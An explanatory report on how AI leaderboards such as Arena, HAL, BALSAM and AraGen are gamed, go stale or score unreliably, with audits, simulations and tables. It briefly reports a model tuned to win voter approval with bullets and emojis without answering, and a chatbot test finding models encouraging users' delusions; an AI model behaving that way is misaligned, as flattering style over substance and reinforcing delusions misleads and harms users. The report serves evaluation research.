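In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The high rank confused people who had tried the model. Meta had customised the listed version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the version available for download.

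Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement of 8 April. Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the board, and said it would revise its rules.

Surge AI, which sells human judgements of models' answers, said that when someone asked the experimental version the time, it produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but did not answer the question.

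The episode shows that Meta had tuned a model to Arena's voters and that the listed rating belonged to a different model from the one people could download. More votes would have made that rating more precise but no more relevant to the downloadable model. The episode does not prove that Meta published the luckiest result from its 27 private variants, because nobody outside Meta and Arena knows whether the listed model was one of them or how the others scored.

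Arena's rules now cover part of this problem. Arena says a developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The developer must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the versions turn out to differ, though it hasn't published a method for checking models that run only on a developer's own servers.

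### Unequal shares of the data

Each battle gives the two models' developers a real user's request, and sometimes the vote as well. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. Together, the 83 models with downloadable weights had 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%.

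Arena objected that the audit put open models at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. Arena includes every model with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama. The audit separates models like Llama from those with more fully open licences, and the two groups total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The audit also found large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models took part in as many as 34% of the battles the team sampled, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Luck inflates these maximum figures, just as it inflates the best score among many variants. With 150 battles a day, a model with a constant 26% chance of appearing in each battle would probably reach about 34% on its highest day out of 40. But luck can't explain the tenfold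 difference between Google and Reka.

Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a site that depends on volunteers, who might leave if they kept getting answers from weak models. But the practice also gives the developers of leading models more data for improving them. A developer that serves its own model receives every request Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers had to ask Arena for a 20% sample. Entering more private variants also brings in more requests. Cohere collected about three times as many with three variants as with one.

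These requests help predict future ones, because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. In March 2025, more than a quarter of the requests duplicated or nearly duplicated others. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many battles it counts for the most common requests, which removes about 10% of votes.

### Training on Arena's data

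To measure how much data from Arena battles could help, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of training. The Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of each copy's examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. The team then tested the copies on ArenaHard, with an OpenAI model judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

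| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. If Arena's visitors had voted as the judge did, that rise would correspond to about 205 rating points.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of 112% on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models much as people do and still exaggerate the effect of one kind of training, if that training suits the judge. The size of the gain on Arena is therefore unknown, although some gain seems likely when the training examples come from the same site as the requests.

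The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the improvement was specific to Arena and might reflect overfitting. This is less convincing, because a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning more of the law or biology that MMLU tests. A better comparison would use new requests from people who don't visit Arena. If the win rate rose there too, Arena's data would be good training material. Developers would still have unequal access to it, but a higher rank would reflect a real improvement.

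### Models that quietly disappear

Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. Singh and colleagues call these models "silently deprecated". The two groups must overlap, because they add up to more than 243.

Arena removed 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of the others. The researchers call this disproportionate and say that open models made up 64% of the removals, but their own counts and rates imply about 110 of the 205 removed models, or 54%. Open models were 51% of the whole list. Arena removed most models of every kind, and the larger problem was that it hadn't told anyone.

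Arena keeps a removed model's old votes. This can distort the Bradley-Terry ratings, which assume that a model's strength stays the same in every battle. Arena's requests change over time, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model is good at Russian but was removed in 2023, its rating never reflects that skill.

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when a model is removed partway through, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. If B and D fought equally often on both tasks, B would win 55% of the time and lead by about 35 points. If D were removed after the first task, B would appear to lead by about 382 points. In the full simulation, removing D halfway through changed the order of all four models.

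The ratings also need enough comparisons linking the models. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, the votes contain no information about which group is stronger. If one group won every battle against the other, the calculation has no finite answer. In another simulation, the researchers limited which pairs of seven models could be compared, and the ratings put four of the models in the wrong order.

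Both simulations show what could happen, but the researchers did not show that Arena's real record had split into separate groups or that any particular model had the wrong rank. Arena still uses the battles of models it no longer lists, which helps keep the others connected. In July 2025 Arena improved its reweighting step, which can correct for unequal numbers of votes but can't supply votes on new kinds of request that a removed model never received. The direct test would be to put some removed models back for a while, as LMSYS did with an old version of GPT-4 in 2023.

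### Five recommendations and Arena's present rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to Arena, which by late 2026 had adopted one in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Only the developer sees an unreleased model's result, and it may withdraw the model | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit | No |
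| Remove equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may remove outdated, inaccessible or inferior models, with no quotas | No |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions | Partly |
| List every removed model | A public list of retired models | Yes |

The list of retired models began on 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena also introduced a warning label for privately tested models. Before the audit, it could list a newly released model once the model had 2,000 votes, even if all of them came from private testing. In its reply, Arena promised to mark such scores "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label it introduced that September, "preliminary", applies to any model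 that had a private test and stays until the model has "enough" new votes. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

This label addresses luck, because a lucky variant's rating should fall when new people vote on it. But a developer can still choose the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and the label doesn't show how many others the developer rejected.

The recommendation on choosing battles came from an earlier paper by Arena's own team. If n is the number of votes on a pair of models and v is a measure of how much its results vary, the paper proposed choosing the pair with a probability proportional to:

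√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

This is the expected reduction in uncertainty from one more vote. If v is equal, a pair with 10 votes would be over 900 times as likely to be chosen next as a pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was using the rule. Giving public models equal chances of being chosen is simpler and probably fairer than the practice the audit found, but Arena still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

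*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy of 30 April, said that new and leading models might appear more often. The later version omits this example but keeps the exception it illustrated. Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Developers of unreleased models also receive conversation data to help improve them.

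Developers might stop using Arena if it published every private score, because they may need to test unfinished models without journalists treating each result as news. Arena could instead publish only the number of variants a developer tested before each release, so that readers could judge how much luck might have helped.

### Owners and customers

When Singh and colleagues began their audit, Arena was still a project run by university researchers. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. The next month it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Lightspeed Venture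 Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million investment that October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena sells evaluations, and its customers include laboratories whose models it ranks. No source reports that a developer has paid for a higher rank, and an obviously biased leaderboard would soon lose its value. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect the leaderboard's rules. For example, a strict limit on private variants would inconvenience the developers that test most often, which may also be Arena's best customers.

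### Rigged votes

People can also vote dishonestly. Singh and colleagues did not test this, but they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who showed that people could cheaply identify which model had written an anonymous answer and then vote for the one they wanted to promote. Min and colleagues (2025) and Zhao and colleagues (2024) also found that dishonest voting could raise a model's rank.

A simple calculation suggests how many votes this might take. If a model has 5,000 votes and wins half of its battles against equally strong opponents, another 100 wins would raise its win rate to 51.0% and its rating by about 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The cheat could vote for the model only when it appeared. Casting 100 votes would require about 5,000 battles if the model took part in 2% of them, but about 300 if it took part in 34%, the share recorded on one day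 in the audit. Models that Arena shows more often are therefore easier to promote dishonestly.

Arena limits votes from each internet address and tries to block automated voters. It also discards conversations in which someone asks a model to identify itself; these account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These defences should stop crude attacks but would be less effective against someone who recognised a model by its writing style, voted honestly in all other battles and used several internet connections. Singh and colleagues warn that manipulation could be easier for developers, who know their own models' aliases and when testing starts.

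### Correcting for style

Honest voters may still reward a long, neatly formatted answer over a better one. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. With only length included, it looks like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + g × x)/400))

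As before, d is A's rating minus B's. x is the difference in length between the two answers, and g is the number of points that each unit of extra length is worth to voters. The computer estimates g and the ratings together from all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which normally means a lead of 70 points, but 50 of those points come from A's longer answers. A's corrected lead is then 20 points, and the formula predicts A would win only 53% of battles if both models wrote answers of the same length.

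This correction reduces the advantage of training a model to write at length or use lots of bold text. But length and quality often go together. If voters prefer a model's answers because they include a necessary explanation, the correction may take away points the model deserved. It also doesn't adjust for unmeasured features, such as flattery or the emojis in Maverick's answers. Arena publishes corrected and uncorrected rankings for text, images, documents and search. In August 2025 it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search, after finding that style affected votes differently there.

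Arena has since used the same method to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the formula before counting these votes in May.

Correcting for style does not measure whether an answer is true. Surge AI reread 500 of Arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them, giving examples in which voters had chosen answers with invented facts. The company competes with Arena for customers, and its readers' judgments are not an independent standard. Even so, a vote records only which answer a visitor preferred, and few visitors are likely to check facts before voting.

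### What outsiders cannot check

Arena has released its ranking software and the history of every leaderboard it has published. In mid-2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026 Arena was promising only "a fraction of the data". Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the full ranking or examine the votes that Arena discards.

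The private tests are even harder to study because Arena doesn't publish which developer ran each one, how the rejected variants scored or how much conversation data the developer received. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of these tests by about mid-2025, alongside about 400 public models.

The leaderboard history can be used to check whether developers are choosing lucky variants. If they are, the ratings of models with a "preliminary" label should tend to fall after release, as new votes come in. Ratings also move when Arena changes its formula or its mix of requests, so the check would need a control group of models that had no private tests. It would detect only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. A variant that a developer chose because it suits Arena's voters would keep its high rating as more people voted.

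## Surveys and records of out-of-date results

Arena's ratings change as people vote, but most leaderboards test a model once and then leave its score on the page. The score can go stale in five ways:

- Leading models do so well on the test that it no longer separates them.
- The operator changes the questions or the scoring program, but older entries keep their old scores.
- A company changes the model that it offers under a particular name.
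- The operator doesn't test newer models, so a correct score gets a misleading rank.
- The board closes or stops updating, but people still cite it.

### A survey of 1,045 leaderboards

In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards for models with at least a billion parameters. They searched GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that listed published results on thousands of benchmarks. They read each leaderboard's documentation and, where they could, the history of changes to its code. When something was unclear, they wrote to the operators.

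According to the paper, 99% of the boards had only one major release. But 566 of the boards were on Papers with Code, and almost none of those had a version history to check. Of the other 479, nine (about 2%) had a later major release. Operators hadn't necessarily neglected the rest, because they can add models every week without a major release.

Operators' reply rates are better evidence of neglect. The researchers started 651 discussions with leaderboards on Hugging Face and got replies to 263 (40%). On GitHub, they got replies to 422 of 834 (51%). Some operators who didn't reply may have been busy, but a user who reported a wrong score would have had roughly an even chance of an answer. The researchers also confirmed 476 faults, such as missing scores and broken submission forms. Operators had fixed 207 of them by the end of the study, sometimes with the researchers' help.

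Zhao and colleagues found 379 leaderboards on Hugging Face but excluded 101 because their pages still showed errors after repeated checks. The survey therefore probably makes leaderboards look better maintained than they were.

### Saturated tests

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks by comparing the first and fifth models on each. If s1 and s5 are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions, then:

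E = √([s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] / √n)

saturation index = e^(−((s1 − s5) / E)²)

E is an allowance for chance. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows much larger than E.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the two models score 90% and 88%. E is then 7.9 percentage points and the index is 0.94, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. The usual formula for sampling error, which divides by n instead of √n, would make E only 1.4 points and the index 0.13, which they class as low. They chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are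 saturated.

With the square root, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. Some of these might still have room for improvement, because the index depends on the gap between models, not on how close they are to full marks. For example, five models tied at 40% would get an index of 1.

Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The rise with age was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks is more surprising, because it means many tests stopped separating the leading models within two years of release.

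Akhtar and colleagues compared different benchmarks at one time instead of following each from its release, so these percentages do not measure how fast any one test loses its usefulness. They also required reasonably current leaderboard results, which excluded old tests that everyone had abandoned. The true effect of age could therefore be larger.

Tests with more questions were less saturated. This is partly because a larger n makes E smaller in the formula, but larger tests also measure small differences more precisely. Keeping test questions private showed no benefit, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Still, a hidden test set protects only against memorisation, and models can also saturate a test by getting better at the task.

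### Scores from old settings

An old score may come from a version of the test that no longer exists. Liu (2026) studied this problem in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, using τ²-bench, which tests agents (language models that use software to carry out tasks) on simulated customer service. The benchmark's operators keep a record of what each agent did, so Liu could score the same record with different versions of the grading program.

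In one release, the operators corrected the grading of the banking tasks, warned users that scores would change, and published tables from before and after the correction. The correction reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

An earlier release had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The operators listed the changes but didn't warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older sets of records, 77 of the 800 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. One model lost 7 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

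Rescoring old records takes much less computation than rerunning the models, but it can introduce new errors. The newer grading program did not recognise how the operators had recorded four sets of telephone-company tasks, and it left out tools that the simulated customer needed, so the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A maintainer would probably notice a drop that large, but the program still printed each score as if it were valid.

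A model's result can also become out of date when someone runs the model with better agent software. In late 2025 the team behind Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific findings. About a week later, on 3 December, the team announced that the benchmark was solved, according to the board's *Insights* page. The same model had done far better with different agent software, Claude Code. The board now lists that combination at 77.8% by automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. The first result was accurate for the original software, but it understated what the model could do.

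### Changed models under the same name

Retesting a model can reveal whether a company has changed it, but an unchanged model's answers can also vary. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also put the same questions to a single version twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A retest has to find a bigger difference than this to show that the model has changed. The March and June versions had separate names, so the comparison isn't evidence of a hidden change.

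*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that test results for ChatGPT-5 changed between August and October 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts to check whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. In the results that the Spiral-Bench leaderboard published in August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones. When the paper's researchers tested the model through OpenAI's API in October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar margin.

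Fourteen prompts is a small sample, and two separate teams ran the tests. But ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI can also reassign the model name the researchers used to a newer version. Anyone who chose or rejected ChatGPT-5 in October because of its August score would probably have been relying on a different model's score.

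Many companies also offer model names that are supposed to refer to one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with one of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that measured how strongly agents took on the preferences of the model that evaluated them. In May 2026 the average effect over eight runs was 1.18, but in June the same experiment gave exactly 0 in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but eight results of exactly zero could also mean that part of the test software had stopped working.

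*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that, in another model with a fixed version name, one component of the model's bias halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same. A single overall score might have hidden this change. The paper advises researchers to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes on a larger scale, monitoring 189 services, each a particular model run by a particular company, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared the averages of successive sets of 24 replies. They recorded a change only if the difference was far outside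 the service's usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, or a little under one per service per year of monitoring. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI services. Although anyone can keep an exact copy of a downloadable model, a company that runs it for customers can compress it, change its instructions or move it to different hardware. A leaderboard that downloads the weights and runs the model itself, as Hugging Face's did, avoids this problem.

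Chauvin and colleagues could not tell a changed model from changed hardware or software, and they did not rerun any benchmark to see whether scores had changed. They asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

This kind of monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per service at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. An earlier project, DailyBench, tried to run a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A leaderboard could use the cheap check as an alarm and repeat the full test only when something changes. Most services don't reveal the probabilities this check needs, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs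 only the text of the replies and reports trying it on 131 services.

Changes to an LLM judge can also make scores stale. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may update or withdraw a judge without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation. Two models given the same test six months apart may then have been scored by different judges under the same name. The Qwen judge on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard is safer in this respect because the operator can download its weights and keep a copy.

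### Missing models

Top-ranked models are usually overtaken quickly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A leaderboard that adds no models for four months is therefore likely to rank the wrong model first.

HELM Arabic lacked important models from the start, since its newest open models built for Arabic were already more than a year old. Mai and colleagues could have tested newer ones, but they would have had to change the test conditions to include models whose reasoning they couldn't switch off.

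Neither is likely to happen now, because HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations. An Arabic model that wasn't on the leaderboard by 1 June 2026 will not be added.

HAL has also stopped adding models while its team works on measuring how reliable agents are, and most of its top entries date from 2025. The team's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), explains that leaderboards often lack the latest models because a single agent benchmark can take weeks if the tasks run one after another. HAL's software saves time by running many tasks at once, but the team must still pay for the models and maintain the board.

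### Boards that stopped

In 2025 Ai2, an American research institute, announced that it would archive its collection of leaderboards in mid-May; an earlier notice had given the end of April. Ai2 said it would accept no new submissions but planned to keep showing past results. It is unclear whether those results are still available.

Papers with Code closed that July, about nine months after Zhao and colleagues finished their survey. The closure removed the pages of 566 of the 1,045 leaderboards they had surveyed. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta, the site's owner, shut it down and that its address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers. Codesota presents itself as a successor, so it has an interest in describing the loss as serious, but Coursera also reports the closure and adds that the data is still public. Researchers can therefore recover an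 old ranking from the data, but readers who follow a link in an old paper won't find it.

Niels, of Hugging Face's open-source team, is trying to revive the site. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and build leaderboards, and checks the results himself. Keeping thousands of boards current could then take much less work, but the scores would still come from different teams using their own settings.

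A leaderboard that no longer updates can still be useful. Gordienko and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard to study voting rules after Hugging Face had retired it, and the age of the models didn't matter for that purpose. It matters more when someone compares a new model with an old list, as Boukhalfa and colleagues did with HELM Arabic four months after it had stopped adding evaluations. Beating the models on that list is little evidence of how a new model compares with those released later.

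Errors can also remain on a leaderboard that is no longer updated. HAL had tested nine models on airline customer service with two kinds of agent software, one built for that benchmark and one for general use. On tasks that involved the airline's database, the general software scored 13 points lower. Liu found that it often ended a conversation in a way that didn't trigger the grading program. Only 51% of its attempts had been graded, compared with 98% for the specialized software, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the attempts, the gap disappeared.

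Liu also found that HAL had counted some costs twice. The team confirmed the errors within five weeks and added notes to the site in October 2026. However, it had archived the project's code in July, and the site still shows the original scores and costs beside the notes. A survey of agent testing from the same research group, dated two weeks after the notes, still cites HAL's cost reporting as an example of shared infrastructure.

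### Fresh scores or comparable ones

An operator can keep a leaderboard current by replacing outdated tests, but the new scores are then not comparable with the old ones. Suppose model A scored 95, 80, 75 and 70 on a leaderboard's four tests last year, and a new model, B, scores 96, 82, 76 and 72. The first test is nearly saturated, so the operator wants to replace it with a harder one, on which A would score 40 and B 50. B is better than A on all five tests, but its average on the new set would be 70, while A's average on the old set was 80.

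| What the operator does | A's average | B's average | Cost of retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the four old tests | 80.0 | 81.5 | None |
| Replaces the first test but keeps A's old average | 80.0 | 70.0 | None |
| Replaces the first test and runs A on the new one | 66.3 | 70.0 | $100 for each old model |
| Compares the models only on the three remaining tests | 75.0 | 76.7 | None |

Replacing the test without running A again puts the weaker model ahead by ten points. Keeping the old tests gives the right order but hides most of the difference in ability that the hard test would reveal. The best solution is to run the old models on the new test, but this costs $30,000 if the board has 300 of them. The operator could instead test only the top 20 for $2,000 and move the others to an archive. The operator cannot test an old model if its developer has withdrawn it.

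Real costs vary widely. HAL lists one model's run on a scientific programming test at $1.74 and another's on a web-browsing test at $1,609.92. Even if HAL counted the second cost twice, as it did with some others, testing 100 models at half that figure would cost about $80,000.

Repairing a test causes the same problem as replacing one. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing faulty tasks from five benchmarks raised the average score on each. If an operator removed such tasks and tested only new models on the repaired version, they would seem better than they were.

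On some leaderboards, adding new models can change the order of the old ones. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined 141 updates to GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for models that predict future values in a series of numbers. GIFT-Eval ranks each model by its average place across the tests. In 14 of the updates, a total of 20 pairs of top-ten models changed order although nobody had rerun either model in the pair. Ranking by the geometric mean of the models' errors would not have reversed any of these pairs. Adding model C had the same effect in the earlier Borda count example.

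Operators have made different compromises between keeping results current and keeping them comparable over time. *ArmBench-LLM 1.0*, an Armenian board, added many new tasks but kept its original exam questions, which allows some comparison with older results. τ²-bench shows results from its old and new versions on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them. Google's Android Bench prioritized current results. On 8 July 2026, it moved to a new testing framework, added eight models and archived six, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). This helps programmers choose among current models but makes progress over several years harder to follow.

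### What public pages leave out

Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on documents and code histories, which don't record how long models wait in a queue or whether a company has changed a model since its test. Arena's page didn't show most of the removals that Singh and colleagues later found in records of its battles. Akhtar and colleagues relied on published leaderboards, and they note that many of these omit recent models. A benchmark might look less saturated than it is because its leaderboard lacks the newest models' scores.

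Liu found HAL's errors only by decrypting its logs and recalculating the results. One entry listed a cost of $149.98 for fifty airline tasks when the true cost was $74.99, and readers would have found either figure plausible. HAL's site now has notes warning about such figures, but people who have already copied the numbers into a paper or spreadsheet will not see them.

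## Comparing the rules that leaderboards have adopted

Operators have tried to prevent gaming and stale results with rules on who may submit a model, who may see the questions and what happens to old scores. Few have measured whether their rules work. The best evidence comes from leaderboards that changed a test or a scoring method and published results from before and after the change.

### Limits on submissions

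Version 2 of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard accepts five models per organisation per week. Hugging Face presents the limit as a way to give more organisations a turn. The limit would do little to prevent gaming, because the board's questions and harness are public, so a developer can test a hundred versions of a model on its own computers and submit only the best. SILMA.AI allows each organisation one submission a month on its Arabic Broad Leaderboard, but it too publishes its questions and scoring program.

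A limit does more when the questions are secret, because submitting a model is then the only way to learn its score. Even so, a much stricter limit removes less luck than one might expect. If a developer keeps the best of many equally good versions, as in the Arena example, one submission a month gives it 12 attempts a year, and the best score will be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average. Five a week gives it 260 attempts, and the best score will be about 2.8 standard errors too high. Cutting the attempts by 95% therefore removes less than half of the inflation. (Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation would be smaller in both cases.)

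Honest developers with many small models bear most of the cost, since they have to wait. A dishonest developer can open more accounts.

### Hidden test sets

In September 2024 the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority launched BALSAM, an Arabic leaderboard (Middle East AI News, *Arabic LLM index launched at GAIN*). *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 37,419 questions. Only a small group responsible for quality checks and the platform can see the questions, and most of the team know only the raw material they contributed.

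Much of that raw material was already public. The team translated 483 datasets from English collections, including TruthfulQA, whose questions had leaked into many models on Hugging Face's first board. It also took samples from 68 public Arabic datasets. The 16 datasets it wrote from scratch contain 1,755 prompts, about 3% of BALSAM's test and practice questions combined. Developers can't tell which public questions BALSAM uses, but their models may have learned some of them.

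Hidden questions also stop being secret when an operator sends them to a model on somebody else's servers. Developers can enter BALSAM by giving the address of a service that runs their model, and the platform sends the questions there. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a company can store every question it receives this way and later train on it.

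Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, restricts repeat entries on its SEAL leaderboards. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) explains that a model can normally enter only the first time its developer encounters a set of questions. If a company enters one model in May, its August model must be tested on new questions. Scale planned to refresh the questions several times a year. In exceptional cases, such as a major launch, it may list a later model anyway, greyed out and with a warning. This exception keeps the board more current, but it probably helps large companies most, because their launches attract the most attention.

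The best evidence that hidden questions work is GSM1k, Scale AI's private version of GSM8K, which showed that some models' GSM8K scores were inflated. Scale based SEAL's first mathematics board on it. But Scale's claim that its private datasets "can't be gamed" is too strong, because developers know that SEAL tests mathematics and coding, and they can train on thousands of similar questions. Scale later said that its boards combine private datasets with open ones, so a SEAL ranking no longer always reflects a hidden test.

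### When the scoring of a hidden test goes wrong

BALSAM first scored written answers with ROUGE and BLEU, two formulas that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. SILMA-9B, a small Arabic model, came first, well ahead of much larger models. The ranking surprised Al-Matham and colleagues, so they read some of the answers.

They found that SILMA-9B was winning because its answers were short. When the correct answer was "Paris", it replied with only that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more and lost marks for the extra ones. BLEU also looks for matching sequences of up to four words, so it often gave zero when the reference answer was shorter than four words. Because Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, neither formula counted "the book" as a match for "book".

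Three people then marked 22 models' answers to 254 questions, making 16,764 judgements. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.11 with ROUGE, 0.13 with BLEU and 0.92 with an LLM judge, so the team switched to the judge.

| Model | Place by ROUGE and BLEU | Place by human marks | Place by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 1 |
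| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The team found this fault because the winner was implausible and team members could read the questions and answers. Outsiders could have noticed the implausible winner but could not have read the questions and answers. If the faulty formulas had put GPT-4o first, the ranking would have looked normal and the fault might have lasted much longer.

Secrecy also makes disagreements about quality hard to settle, because outsiders can't check the data for errors. AlQadi and colleagues, who run the rival board QIMMA, list BALSAM as having no quality validation. But Al-Matham and colleagues say that 16 people reviewed random samples from every BALSAM dataset, found problems in 10% of the datasets, and edited or removed the faulty material.

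### Tests replaced on a schedule

AraGen, which tests written Arabic answers, keeps its questions private temporarily. Inception, an Abu Dhabi company that develops the Jais models, runs it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Under the plan in Hugging Face's *Rethinking LLM Evaluation with 3C3H* (2024), each set of questions stays private for three months. Inception then publishes the questions and scoring code and switches to a new private set of questions.

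Inception first replaced the questions in March 2025. Its paper *Arabic Leaderboards* reports that the top model, OpenAI's o1, fell from 82.67% to 70.25%. Scores in second to fifth place ranged from about 71% to 79% on the old questions and from 52% to 57% on the new ones. Inception had also reworded its instructions to the LLM judge, but on the new questions this raised o1's score by less than one point, so the change of questions must have caused almost all of the fall.

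The old questions had been private, so the most likely explanation is that the new ones were harder. The change gave the leading models room to improve again, but it isn't evidence that anyone had gamed the first set. The order hardly changed, with 5 of the 45 pairs among the top ten models swapping places. The biggest change was GPT-4o's rise from fourth to second, which Inception could not explain at the time.

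Stronger evidence that new questions can expose memorisation comes from an informal test in 2023, which Truong and colleagues recall. The test used easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for it, the chance that all ten successes would be on older problems would have been about one in 185,000.

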